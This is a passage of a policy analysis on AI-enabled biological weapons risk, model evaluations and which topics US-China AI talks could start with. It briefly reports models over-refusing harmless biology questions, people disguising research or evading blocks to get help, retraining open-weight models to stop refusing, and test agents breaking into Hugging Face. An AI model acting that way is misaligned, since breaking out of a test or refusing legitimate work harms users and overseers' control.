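The secondary results look somewhat better for the models. The group that used them had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. In the task with the clearest difference, 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. The group using models also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate stages. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that a language model makes success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

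The participants' experience helps explain the small effect. Models often gave wrong answers in the task that required precise genetic information, and novices are poorly equipped to notice such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to language models lost confidence in them, while those without access became more convinced that they were missing out.

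The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to join the tasks into one continuous project. But a real group might have more time, a trained member and a newer model, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members had an obvious interest in the outcome, was one of two funders. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

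No comparable trial of 2026 models is known, so the best evidence on novices comes from trials of models that their developers have since replaced several times.

### Why developers restrict their models anyway

In June 2025, OpenAI said it expected its upcoming models to reach the high-risk class in its safety policy (Fortune, 2025). The company was worried that the models could help people without scientific training make biological weapons.

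Anthropic defines two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one.

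Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks earlier, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as if they did. The CB-1 designation is therefore partly a precaution, and does not prove that the model can enable a graduate to make bioweapons.

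The evidence behind the CB-2 finding includes ratings from experts who tried to get dangerous help from Mythos 5.1. They scored it on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4 for biology or chemistry.

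In another exercise, five teams, each with a biologist and a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the other three, and the best of those three beat one of the plant disease specialists' teams on every measure. Five teams are far too few for a firm conclusion, and none worked without the model, but the result suggests that a model can make up for much of a trained biologist's lack of specialist knowledge, at least in planning.

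Mythos 5.1 also made mistakes that take expertise to catch. Its plans were too optimistic, it got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and it presented guesses as figures. Users who knew how to challenge it tended to catch these errors, while others carried them forward. The novices in the 2025 trial also had trouble catching such errors. This suggests that AI may help a trained person more than a beginner, which a trial that recruits only beginners would miss.

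CB-2 has become harder to rule out. In June 2026 Anthropic described its finding for Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, pointed out that the CB-2 finding depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. These are slow and small, and new models arrive every few months.

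The trial's null result and a precautionary threshold can both be sound. The trial measured how much 2025 models helped the average novice, whereas a developer has to decide how to release a 2026 model to millions of people, a few of whom may be skilled and malicious. The developer also has to weigh the harm from releasing a dangerous model against the harm from restricting a safe one. Suppose a company sees only a 5% chance that its model would seriously help an attacker, but expects the resulting harm to be 100 times as great as the harm from turning away legitimate researchers. The expected harm from an unrestricted release is then five times the harm from the restrictions (0.05 × 100 = 5), so the company should restrict the model even though the restrictions will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

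Turning researchers away is a real drawback, however. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocks by about 85% because the model was refusing too many harmless ones. The company kept its block on virology and other work with both peaceful and harmful uses. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models for several developers, shows that one Anthropic model was still answering only about 37% of harmless biology questions in a regular test this autumn, before the share rose to 57% in early November.

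### What design tools have produced

The best-known result for design tools is a set of working viruses whose genomes an AI model wrote. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in California posted the work in September 2025. One of them, Brian Hie, told Science News (*AI generated its first working genome*) that no AI had generated an entire genome before. The peer-reviewed version, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the journal Science in August 2026.

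Researchers used AI models that learn from DNA roughly as a chatbot learns from text to design variations on a well-studied bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria and does not infect people. They built nearly 300 of the designs and found that 16 worked, according to CAS, the American Chemical Society's information service. Some performed about as well as their natural relatives. Drug Target Review reports that a mixture of them overcame two strains of bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus, a promising result for medicine.

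About one design in 18 worked, so computation replaced much of the invention but none of the testing. CAS argues that the hard part is now mostly building genomes and finding out which ones work, because as genomes get longer, the number of designs to test rises much faster than the cost of computing. The team members were experts, had a natural template and chose a very small genome. Their success does not show that even experts could design a virus dangerous to people, let alone that a novice could.

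Work by King and colleagues shows that an AI model can propose whole genomes that function, which was uncertain before 2025. They recommend expert oversight and suggest leaving sensitive viral data out of such models' training data, Drug Target Review reports. Excluding that data is a weaker safeguard for an open-weight model, because someone with the data and the skill could train it further. The International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 countries back, found potential for misuse in 23% of high-performing biological AI tools, according to a summary by Fattahi (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The figure does not show how much any of these tools would help an attacker.

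### The case that AI adds little

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle. Biology depends on tacit knowledge, the feel for a procedure that people acquire by doing it and can rarely put into words. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. It turned to sarin, a nerve gas, and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. A chatbot would have given the cult more information, but it is unclear whether its biological weapons failed for lack of information.

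The 2025 trial supports the sceptics, and Hong and colleagues conclude that high scores on written tests may overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory. By contrast, RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* reports that models gave usable guidance for a difficult procedure and argues that they can already guide motivated users towards a weapon. In the trial, though, usable guidance made only a modest difference. On one task for which the models gave step-by-step instructions, 69% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without.

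Experts disagree about how large the risk is. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said there was no scientific consensus on it, though he thought scientists and governments were unprepared, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, told the same newspaper that his group anticipated a large bioweapon incident in the next year. No published evidence supports a timeframe that specific. The disagreement will be hard to settle because, as Steph Guerra of RAND pointed out, nobody can run the decisive experiment of letting a person try to build a weapon.

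The sceptics' argument seems right for complete beginners using 2025 models. It is weaker for people with laboratory training, who have the tacit knowledge and can catch a model's mistakes. There are far fewer of these people than chatbot users, but far more than there are specialists who could once have done the work alone.

### Models that cross borders

Each country is exposed to risks from models released in the other, because a developer's filters, account bans and later fixes do not apply to downloaded copies of an open-weight model in either country. Chinese companies release many of the strongest open-weight models, but American ones are popular too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared first-month downloads from the main public model library when it evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi had about 10% as many downloads as China's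 DeepSeek R1 and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss, which implies that gpt-oss was downloaded at least roughly twice as often as R1.

Extremists already use both American and Chinese models. University of Cambridge researchers found in July 2026 that Boko Haram militants in Africa had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, The Irish Times reports. The militants used AI for propaganda, combat and explosives. The study shows that a determined group will use models regardless of where they come from, but it is not evidence about biology.

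Open-weight models have weaker refusals even before anyone tampers with them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from ten developers. The most cautious model refused almost all questions on dangerous biological topics, the least cautious refused under 10%, and the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half. Models that answer these questions may not be able to answer them well, and many of the least cautious were old or small. But people can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, so even a higher refusal rate would give only limited protection.

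Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, according to The Decoder. If that gap held for biology, which nobody has shown, an open-weight model would match Mythos 5 between October 2026 and January 2027.

Goldsmith, an AI governance specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, argues in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that this danger is not confined to any one state and gives Washington and Beijing a reason to cooperate even while they distrust each other. He accepts that design tools do not yet seem able to produce pathogens that are dangerous on a large scale. The argument for cooperation therefore depends on how the technology is expected to develop, and a government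 that doubts the forecast has less reason to make concessions.

### Who has tested Chinese models

The American and British governments have tested several Chinese models, but mostly for dangers other than biological misuse. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), focuses on the model's ability to attack computer systems. CAISI's work on Kimi K2 Thinking covered cyber skills, software and censorship. Another CAISI evaluation in 2026 included biology questions, but they test scientific reasoning, and a model for drug research could score just as well. There is no known American or British government study of how much a Chinese model would help with biological misuse.

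The Kimi K3 case shows that such a study could be done before a model's parameters are published. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. Those eleven days were the last chance to find a serious biological danger while the company could still keep the model on its own servers.

American evaluations also serve a commercial and political purpose, which makes them a poor basis for joint decisions. When NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, published its evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese official could reasonably treat the findings as advertising, even where the measurements are correct.

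In China, the most relevant work comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation whose monitoring platform tests models from Chinese and American developers for biological and other risks. Its *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models it tracks. This was an overall trend for misuse, so it does not show how any one Chinese model handles dangerous biology. The Chinese government has had different priorities. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, noted that foreign tests tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious users, while Chinese tests look more at whether a model complies with domestic laws and values.

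Even good tests are hard to compare. A model may score higher because the tester gave it better tools or more time, and another laboratory may wrongly conclude that the model is more dangerous. The Washington-based Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and Concordia AI have set up a working group of evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States to agree on terms and on the minimum that a published result should include. They also want to distinguish evidence of a model's ability from evidence of actual risk. Without this work, the two governments could look at the same model and disagree about whether there was a problem.

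### Terrorists, accidents and state programmes

The United States and China share the strongest interest in stopping terrorists and other non-state groups. Neither government gains if a small group obtains a pathogen, since an outbreak could reach both populations whatever the target was. AI also makes the most difference to such groups, because they usually lack the experts that states can hire.

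Laboratory accidents are a shared danger too. AI could make them more likely by encouraging people to attempt work beyond their training. A model's wrong guess, presented as fact, could hinder an attacker, but it could also mislead an honest researcher about a safety precaution. Both countries want to prevent such accidents, and they could share advice on doing so without revealing military secrets. Cooperation is harder politically because American and Chinese officials have blamed each other's laboratories for Covid-19, and talks about preventing accidents would have to avoid becoming an argument about that pandemic.

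Limits on commercial chatbots would hardly slow a state weapons programme, because a state can employ specialists and run its own AI models without safeguards. The Biological Weapons Convention bans such programmes, but a state can describe the work as defence. Both countries belong to the convention, yet the United States has long questioned whether China complies, and China has demanded inspections of American military laboratories. Each denies the other's charge. Each government may also suspect that the other wants biological talks to learn what its rival's laboratories can do.

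The three dangers overlap in practice. In 1979 an accident at a secret Soviet weapons plant killed more than 60 people in the surrounding city, and for over a decade Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Intent is just as hard to judge from a chat log. In September 2026 Anthropic reported finding about 35 research projects in 30 days that might support biological weapons, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The people in its five case studies were working scientists, some of whom had evaded the company's regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic did not name their institutions or countries and could not tell whether they meant harm. The same evidence would fit a weapons programme, a reckless laboratory or a legitimate scientist trying to get around an overcautious filter.

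## Whether to talk, and which risk to take first

Washington and Beijing have agreed to hold an AI dialogue, but they have not settled the agenda, and it is not yet clear that talks will make either country safer. Xiao wrote in September that Beijing had not publicly said what it wanted from the talks, which left Americans to propose much of the agenda. Critics in Washington doubt that the talks can achieve anything. Their objections can help in choosing a first topic, since one that avoids most of them is more likely to survive the next dispute between the two countries.

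### What both countries could gain

The first reason to talk is that both governments want to avoid some of the same harms, such as an accident in the other country. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and according to Xiao, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain them. This shows that a tool from one country can help with an accident in the other, but it is weak evidence about official talks because no diplomat arranged the help.

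Another danger, Xiao argues, is that a country could mistake a false warning or an unintended AI cyberattack for a deliberate act, and might have little time to learn the truth. The evidence for this danger is thin. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said there were still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. He wants experts to develop these scenarios before something goes wrong.

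Both countries also have to worry about third parties. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that terrorists might use AI to shut down critical infrastructure, develop new bioweapons, spread disinformation or attack with drones.

Two countries can share an interest in avoiding a harm and still be unwilling to take on the burden of avoiding it. Suppose each country that adopts a safeguard reduces expected harm by 3 units for itself and 3 for the other. If the burden of adopting it is 1 unit, each country should adopt it whatever the other does. If the burden is 4 units, a country that adopts it alone loses 1. If both adopt it, each gains 2 (3 + 3 − 4). But a country that skips it while the other adopts it gains 3, so each has a reason to promise the safeguard and then skip it.

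Countries can adopt safeguards that require little sacrifice without a bargain, though talks can help spread the idea. Safeguards that require more sacrifice need a bargain and a way to detect cheating. MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to stay with the first kind. They propose "parallel" action, a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which neither country makes its safety measures conditional on the other's. They see the 2024 Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons as an example. Each government already favoured the policy, and the two negotiated only when and how to announce it.

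Rivals have sometimes helped each other make weapons safer. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Both countries benefited if fewer weapons could go off by accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing warhead secrets. Moscow had its own reasons to want such locks, so Washington did not need to inspect Soviet weapons to see the benefit.

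### Objections and replies

Sceptics say that the pledges so far have required no sacrifice. Before Biden and Xi met in 2023, one expert recommended nuclear command as a topic because "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" (Breaking Defense, *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023). Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, calls the Lima statement sensible but denies that it is a template. He thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", the only military capability for which both countries would give up the advantages of AI.

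Sullivan replies that the pledge was hard to get. He had announced the goal of a global accord on the subject in June 2023, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*, and the bilateral version came 17 months later. He writes that China distrusts American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so Beijing had to differ openly with Moscow. This is a good answer to the charge that the pledge was politically easy, but it does not show that either military changed its plans, or resolve McGuire's doubt about harder agreements.

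Talks could also give away secrets. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told the news site Semafor in May that they would probably involve theft of intellectual property. The danger is greatest where safety work can also improve a model's capabilities. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers try to draw out its best performance, and their methods can make the model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and which developers later built into some models. A visiting expert who learned a new method of this kind could use it at home to improve models as well as test them.

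The obvious reply is that officials can discuss which dangers a developer should test for, or when it should report an accident, without describing their best methods. But restricting the talks this way would remove some of the value of the exchange MacCarthy and Schonander want, because they call testing protocols and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) a key subject for the talks. Governments would have to decide for each method whether they can share it, and they might find that they can't share the most useful ones.

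Critics also fear that Beijing will use safety talks to win concessions on chips. The Carnegie Endowment argued in May 2026 that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal that relaxes export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Past negotiations add to this fear. According to the Los Angeles Times, officials in Washington now believe that China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration left American companies worse off. In both cases, Beijing presented itself as the weaker party and obtained better terms.

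Supporters and critics agree that the remedy is to keep chips off the agenda. MacCarthy, Schonander and McGuire all recommend this. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk before the September summit that export controls should stay in the economic channels that already handle them. The governments have since put the AI dialogue in the same channel, under Bessent and He, which makes the two topics harder to separate. A separate agenda might still work, but only if both men are willing to stop meetings from drifting to chips.

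Another worry is that an agreement could give false comfort. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, because applying it meant judging the other government's intent. Talks can also replace action. Kimmel notes that both governments may want talks so they can add to a list of summit results, appear responsible or have an excuse to delay binding rules.

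These failures are a reason to expect little from a pledge that nobody can check and to keep national defences in place during talks. They are a weaker reason to avoid exchanging information, because a warning about a dangerous model can be useful even from a government with mixed motives, provided the recipient can test the model. Talks give false comfort when leaders describe them as protection.

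McGuire's main argument is that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith because it cares more about falling behind the United States than about misuse by terrorists. He writes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and blame Soviet concessions for contributing to the Soviet Union's decline. China also never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Washington and Moscow signed the hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests within nine months of that crisis, after years without substantive results. He argues that an agreement to limit Chinese AI would be impossible to verify and that Beijing would probably break it.

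He would therefore combine a narrow safety dialogue with "maximum pressure". The United States would close the gaps in its chip controls and extend its AI lead to 18 or 24 months. Before the May summit, he had estimated that lead at eight months. He thinks that if China were far behind and afraid of American AI, it would have a reason to accept limits on both countries and would fear being caught if it cheated.

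This prediction is the weakest part of the case. China has been far behind in nuclear warheads for decades, and it has responded by building more of them and refusing limits. Kimmel thinks its pursuit of nuclear parity is the closer parallel to the AI race. McGuire could answer that Washington can keep advanced chips from China, which it could never do with warheads. Even so, a government that felt cornered might conclude that it had to catch up before it could safely talk. Xiao disagrees with McGuire and advises against new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The Shenzhen meeting is weak evidence against her advice, since Trump and Xi met three days after new American chip controls, though they produced little in writing.

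Beijing also questions Washington's good faith. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Chinese state media have accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade, according to Kimmel. Xiao points out that Washington asks to discuss shared risks while treating China's AI development as a strategic threat. Reassurance is unlikely to remove this suspicion, but a topic that doesn't restrict China's technological progress would at least give Beijing less reason for it.

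Some signs suggest that Chinese interest in safety is real. Sullivan recalls that in 2024 Chinese officials regarded loss of control over AI as rather abstract. In July 2026 Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American organisation that campaigns for international limits on AI. It chose the quotations to show that China is willing to coordinate, but they only show the position Xi wants to present in public.

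McGuire has a strong case against a broad bargain that would limit AI development. He does not oppose talks, and he accepts that a terrorist's biological weapon could be catastrophic for both countries and that they will eventually have to cooperate to deal with this risk. The practical disagreement is therefore over how much to expect from talks and what to do about chips in the meantime. A narrow dialogue that gives away no chips or testing secrets seems worth having even if McGuire is mostly right about Beijing, because the United States would lose little by finding that out.

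### Three tests for a first topic

The objections suggest three tests. Both governments should have an interest in preventing the harm, whoever causes it. They should be able to discuss it without revealing military secrets or ways to improve AI models. Each should also have some way to check what the other does, although this matters less when a country would keep its promise out of self-interest, as with the cheap safeguard.

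Qi Haotian (2025), a scholar at Peking University, classifies AI relations between countries by how large a risk is and how easy it is to identify. He adds that countries often disagree about the size of a risk, which makes one keener to cooperate than the other. This is a useful warning about the first test. But his classification leaves out secrecy, and even a large, obvious risk is a poor first topic if nobody can discuss it without revealing secrets.

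In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for shared interests in what each country writes for its own public. In April 2024 they collected 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They read these in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or form of governance discussed. Two of the researchers then independently rated the agreement on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their differences by discussion.

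A comparison of American and Chinese documents found strong agreement on two risks, unreliable systems and systems that tell users too little about how they work. Agreement on dangerous capabilities was moderate overall. It was fairly strong on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though American documents mentioned these far more. The countries also approached the subject differently. In Biden's executive order on AI, the concern was how much a model would add to what an attacker could already do with the internet. A Chinese state institute's safety test listed hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A draft Chinese safety standard mentioned AI-made chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference.

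Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss tests for capabilities relevant to national security and ways to keep such capabilities from non-state actors. They would leave reliability to technical standards bodies. Because more is at stake, the governments would start with a subject on which the documents agree only moderately. That choice is reasonable, but it does not follow from the ratings alone, and Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that dialogue is not always most valuable where the two sides already agree. Their evidence is also old, and the American part relies heavily on Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded.

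For the second test, Bucknall and colleagues offer a more direct comparison. They ask four questions about any joint safety research. Could it make AI more capable everywhere? Could it help a rival catch up? Could it expose other sensitive information? And could it give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software? They apply these to four kinds of work:

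| Type of joint work | Main danger | Why it might still be manageable |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security | The claims can be limited to facts both countries already know |
| Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | A country could shape the rules to favour its own companies | They mostly write down existing knowledge |
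| Shared infrastructure, such as computers for safety research | A rival could use it to build stronger AI or could tamper with it | Some testing software reveals little |
| Methods of evaluating models | Testing methods could improve a rival's models or reveal security knowledge | Tests for false or biased answers are less sensitive |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that cooperation is easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluation, though they do not advise against the latter two. Their ratings are reasoned judgements without numerical scores. They compare risks and leave the size of the benefits to future research, so a protocol could be safe to discuss and still achieve very little.

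### Four places to start

Sullivan would start with human control of nuclear weapons. He told reporters in Lima that "you need to start somewhere", with basic principles, and build from there. This subject has an advantage over the others because it is the only one on which both presidents have already affirmed a sentence.

Xiao would begin with misuse by non-state actors, which she calls perhaps the most promising area, and suggests cyberattacks and biological misuse as the first subjects. Her proposals for cyber risks are more detailed and include a list of protected infrastructure and a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable AI cyber activities. The negative list goes beyond non-state actors, since governments also carry out cyber operations and would have to say which of their own they consider unacceptable. She thinks social effects such as child safety and employment may be even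 less politically sensitive. Those would be easy subjects for a first meeting, but discussing them would not address nuclear or biological danger.

MacCarthy and Schonander also put misuse on their short list, which covers cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would have the two countries exchange technical practices and avoid red lines until trust improves. They warn against pressing China to restrict open-source models, because Beijing would see this as an attack on its main AI strategy. Without such restrictions, the biological agenda could do little about downloaded models.

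Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-run think tank in Beijing, would start with a shared vocabulary of risk. The Chinese chemical test shows why this could help. Two officials could agree that a model should pass a "safety" test for dangerous chemistry even if one means that it avoids forbidden words and the other means that it gives no real help to an attacker. Kimmel sees the same problem in Xi's phrase "secure and controllable", which could refer to protecting users or to protecting China's technology from foreigners.

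Work on shared terms could build on earlier efforts. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and Brookings have held 14 unofficial dialogues since 2019, and each has published three reports on AI terms, according to the Chinese edition of the Tsinghua center's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, similarly proposed that the governments find a way to define urgent safety concerns. Defining terms would expose few secrets, but it can go on for years, which would suit a government that wants to be seen talking. It would work better as the first task on a particular risk than as a topic of its own.

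The last proposal is to use new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software, the freely available code that companies and governments build into their systems. Both countries run much of the same code, so a repair protects both, and anyone can check whether it has been published. But intelligence agencies exploit unrepaired flaws, so each government may want some left unrepaired. There is also little cooperation to build on. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to help organisations strengthen their systems, grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries but initially included no Chinese institution. The company also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Washington could share reports of particular flaws without sharing the model, but Beijing could use those reports to attack systems that had not yet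 been repaired.

### A survey of thirteen experts

Kimmel asked two groups of experts to rate 12 possible topics for a government dialogue from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that the dialogue would make meaningful progress, and value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. The first group was seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The second was six people who worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial dialogues.

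Both groups considered cooperation valuable, but the former officials were more pessimistic about achieving it. They rated only nuclear risk and the repair of open-source software above 50% for feasibility. The unofficial group gave higher feasibility ratings on nearly every topic. Its members may see technical possibilities that the former officials miss. They may also be used to meetings where no one has to make commitments on behalf of a government.

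When topics are ranked by both feasibility and value, the order changes and four lead: AI models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and renewed nuclear talks. Kimmel recommends focusing on the first of these four topics and proposes a working group that begins with low-cost information sharing.

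The survey is a useful record of experienced opinion, but it cannot support fine distinctions. Kimmel found the participants through his own contacts and their referrals. The group of former officials had seven members, so one person changing a rating from 2 to 5 would raise its average by 0.43 points on a scale 4 points wide. The three leading topics besides nuclear talks also overlap heavily, since biosecurity controls are largely a way to stop non-state actors from using AI for biological attacks. An expert worried about that danger could have rated all three highly.

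### Nuclear or biological risk first

"Nuclear" and "biological" each cover several possible conversations, and these do very differently on the three tests.

| Possible first topic | Shared interest | Exposure of secrets | Possibility of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | High: both presidents affirmed it | Low if talks stay with the principle (J) | Poor (J) |
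| AI in early warning and decision support | Moderate: both fear false alarms but want faster software (J) | High (J) | Poor (J) |
| Which biological dangers developers should test for | High among experts, less certain for Beijing (J) | Low | Fair (J) |
| The biological testing methods themselves | Same as for the previous topic (J) | High | Fair (J) |

The entries marked J are judgements. The entry on the presidents is based on the Lima statement. The two unmarked entries on secrets apply what Bucknall and colleagues found about protocols and evaluations in general, and those findings are also expert judgements.

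The nuclear principle scores poorly on verification because each country keeps its launch procedures secret. Weak verification matters little while both governments have their own reasons to keep a person in charge, but it would matter a great deal if one of them came to believe that automation would protect its arsenal. The same secrecy makes early warning a difficult first topic, although AI seems more likely to cause trouble there.

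According to Xiao, the chair's statement at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July called for more cooperation against terrorists' abuse of AI, but Chinese officials have said little publicly about AI and biological weapons specifically. Washington could find out whether Beijing is interested in working on that risk by asking to discuss which dangers to test for, before either side proposes exchanging tests.

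Checking is easier for biology because outsiders can ask a released model dangerous questions and see how it responds. But while Americans can download most leading Chinese models, the US government limits Mythos 5, one of the strongest American models, to approved users in the United States. Chinese officials might reasonably ask for other evidence about models they cannot try.

On these tests, the nuclear principle is the easiest to reaffirm, and biological misuse is the better subject for regular work. The two can proceed in separate meetings. Officials responsible for nuclear forces could write down the principle through a military or three-way channel, while biosecurity specialists from both countries join the dialogue that Bessent and He run. Bessent has already named biological weapons as a possible subject for that dialogue. The specialists could start with a short list of the biological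 capabilities that both countries want developers to test for before release, with an agreed definition of each.

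## Writing down what human control of nuclear weapons means

The Lima principle gives the officers who run nuclear forces very little guidance. They can conclude from the phrase "the decision to use nuclear weapons" that a computer must not order a launch. They cannot tell whether software may declare that an attack is under way, recommend a response or pick the targets. They also cannot tell whether a president may authorise a commander in advance to fire if an attack has destroyed the capital.

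In Bessent's account of Shenzhen, which Reuters reported, a "major military operation" needs human involvement, but nobody has defined the term. A missile attack on a port would surely count. It is less clear whether a cyberattack on a power grid or one drone shooting down another would.

*AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), an article in the Arms Control Association's magazine Arms Control Today, argues that agreements now have to turn the broad political principle of human control into operational safeguards. Drafters would have to decide how much of the sensor-to-launch chain to cover and what a person must do at each point.

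### "In the loop" and other promises

Many governments use the phrase "human in the loop". The Pentagon defined it in 2012, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. A weapon has a human in the loop if an operator must select and authorise each target. If the human is only "on the loop", the weapon acts by itself unless a supervisor stops it.

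This difference matters greatly for nuclear weapons. A launch with an officer in the loop needs the officer's approval, but a launch with an officer only on the loop goes ahead unless the officer stops it, even if the officer is asleep. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that American air and space officers have stressed that humans must be "in or at least on the loop". The officers also ruled out a machine alone deciding to use nuclear weapons, so they probably did not mean to endorse a weapon that fires by default, though their phrase would allow one.

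The Pentagon's definition also fits NC3 poorly because it is about weapons choosing targets, while most of the AI that either country might put into NC3 would handle information.

All five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have promised some form of human control. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) compared their positions and found that all five accept the idea of humans in the loop, but that it is unclear how far their interpretations overlap. The wording in the table comes from the Arms Control Association's collection, and the last column is a judgement.

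| Text | What must stay human | Does it cover warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| Joint American, British and French paper, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Probably |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
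| US defence authorisation law for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions | No |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "ultimate responsibility", and control of "all relevant weapons systems" | Unclear |
| US report to treaty members, May 2026 | a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Probably |
| Russian report to treaty members, 2026 | human judgment in "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

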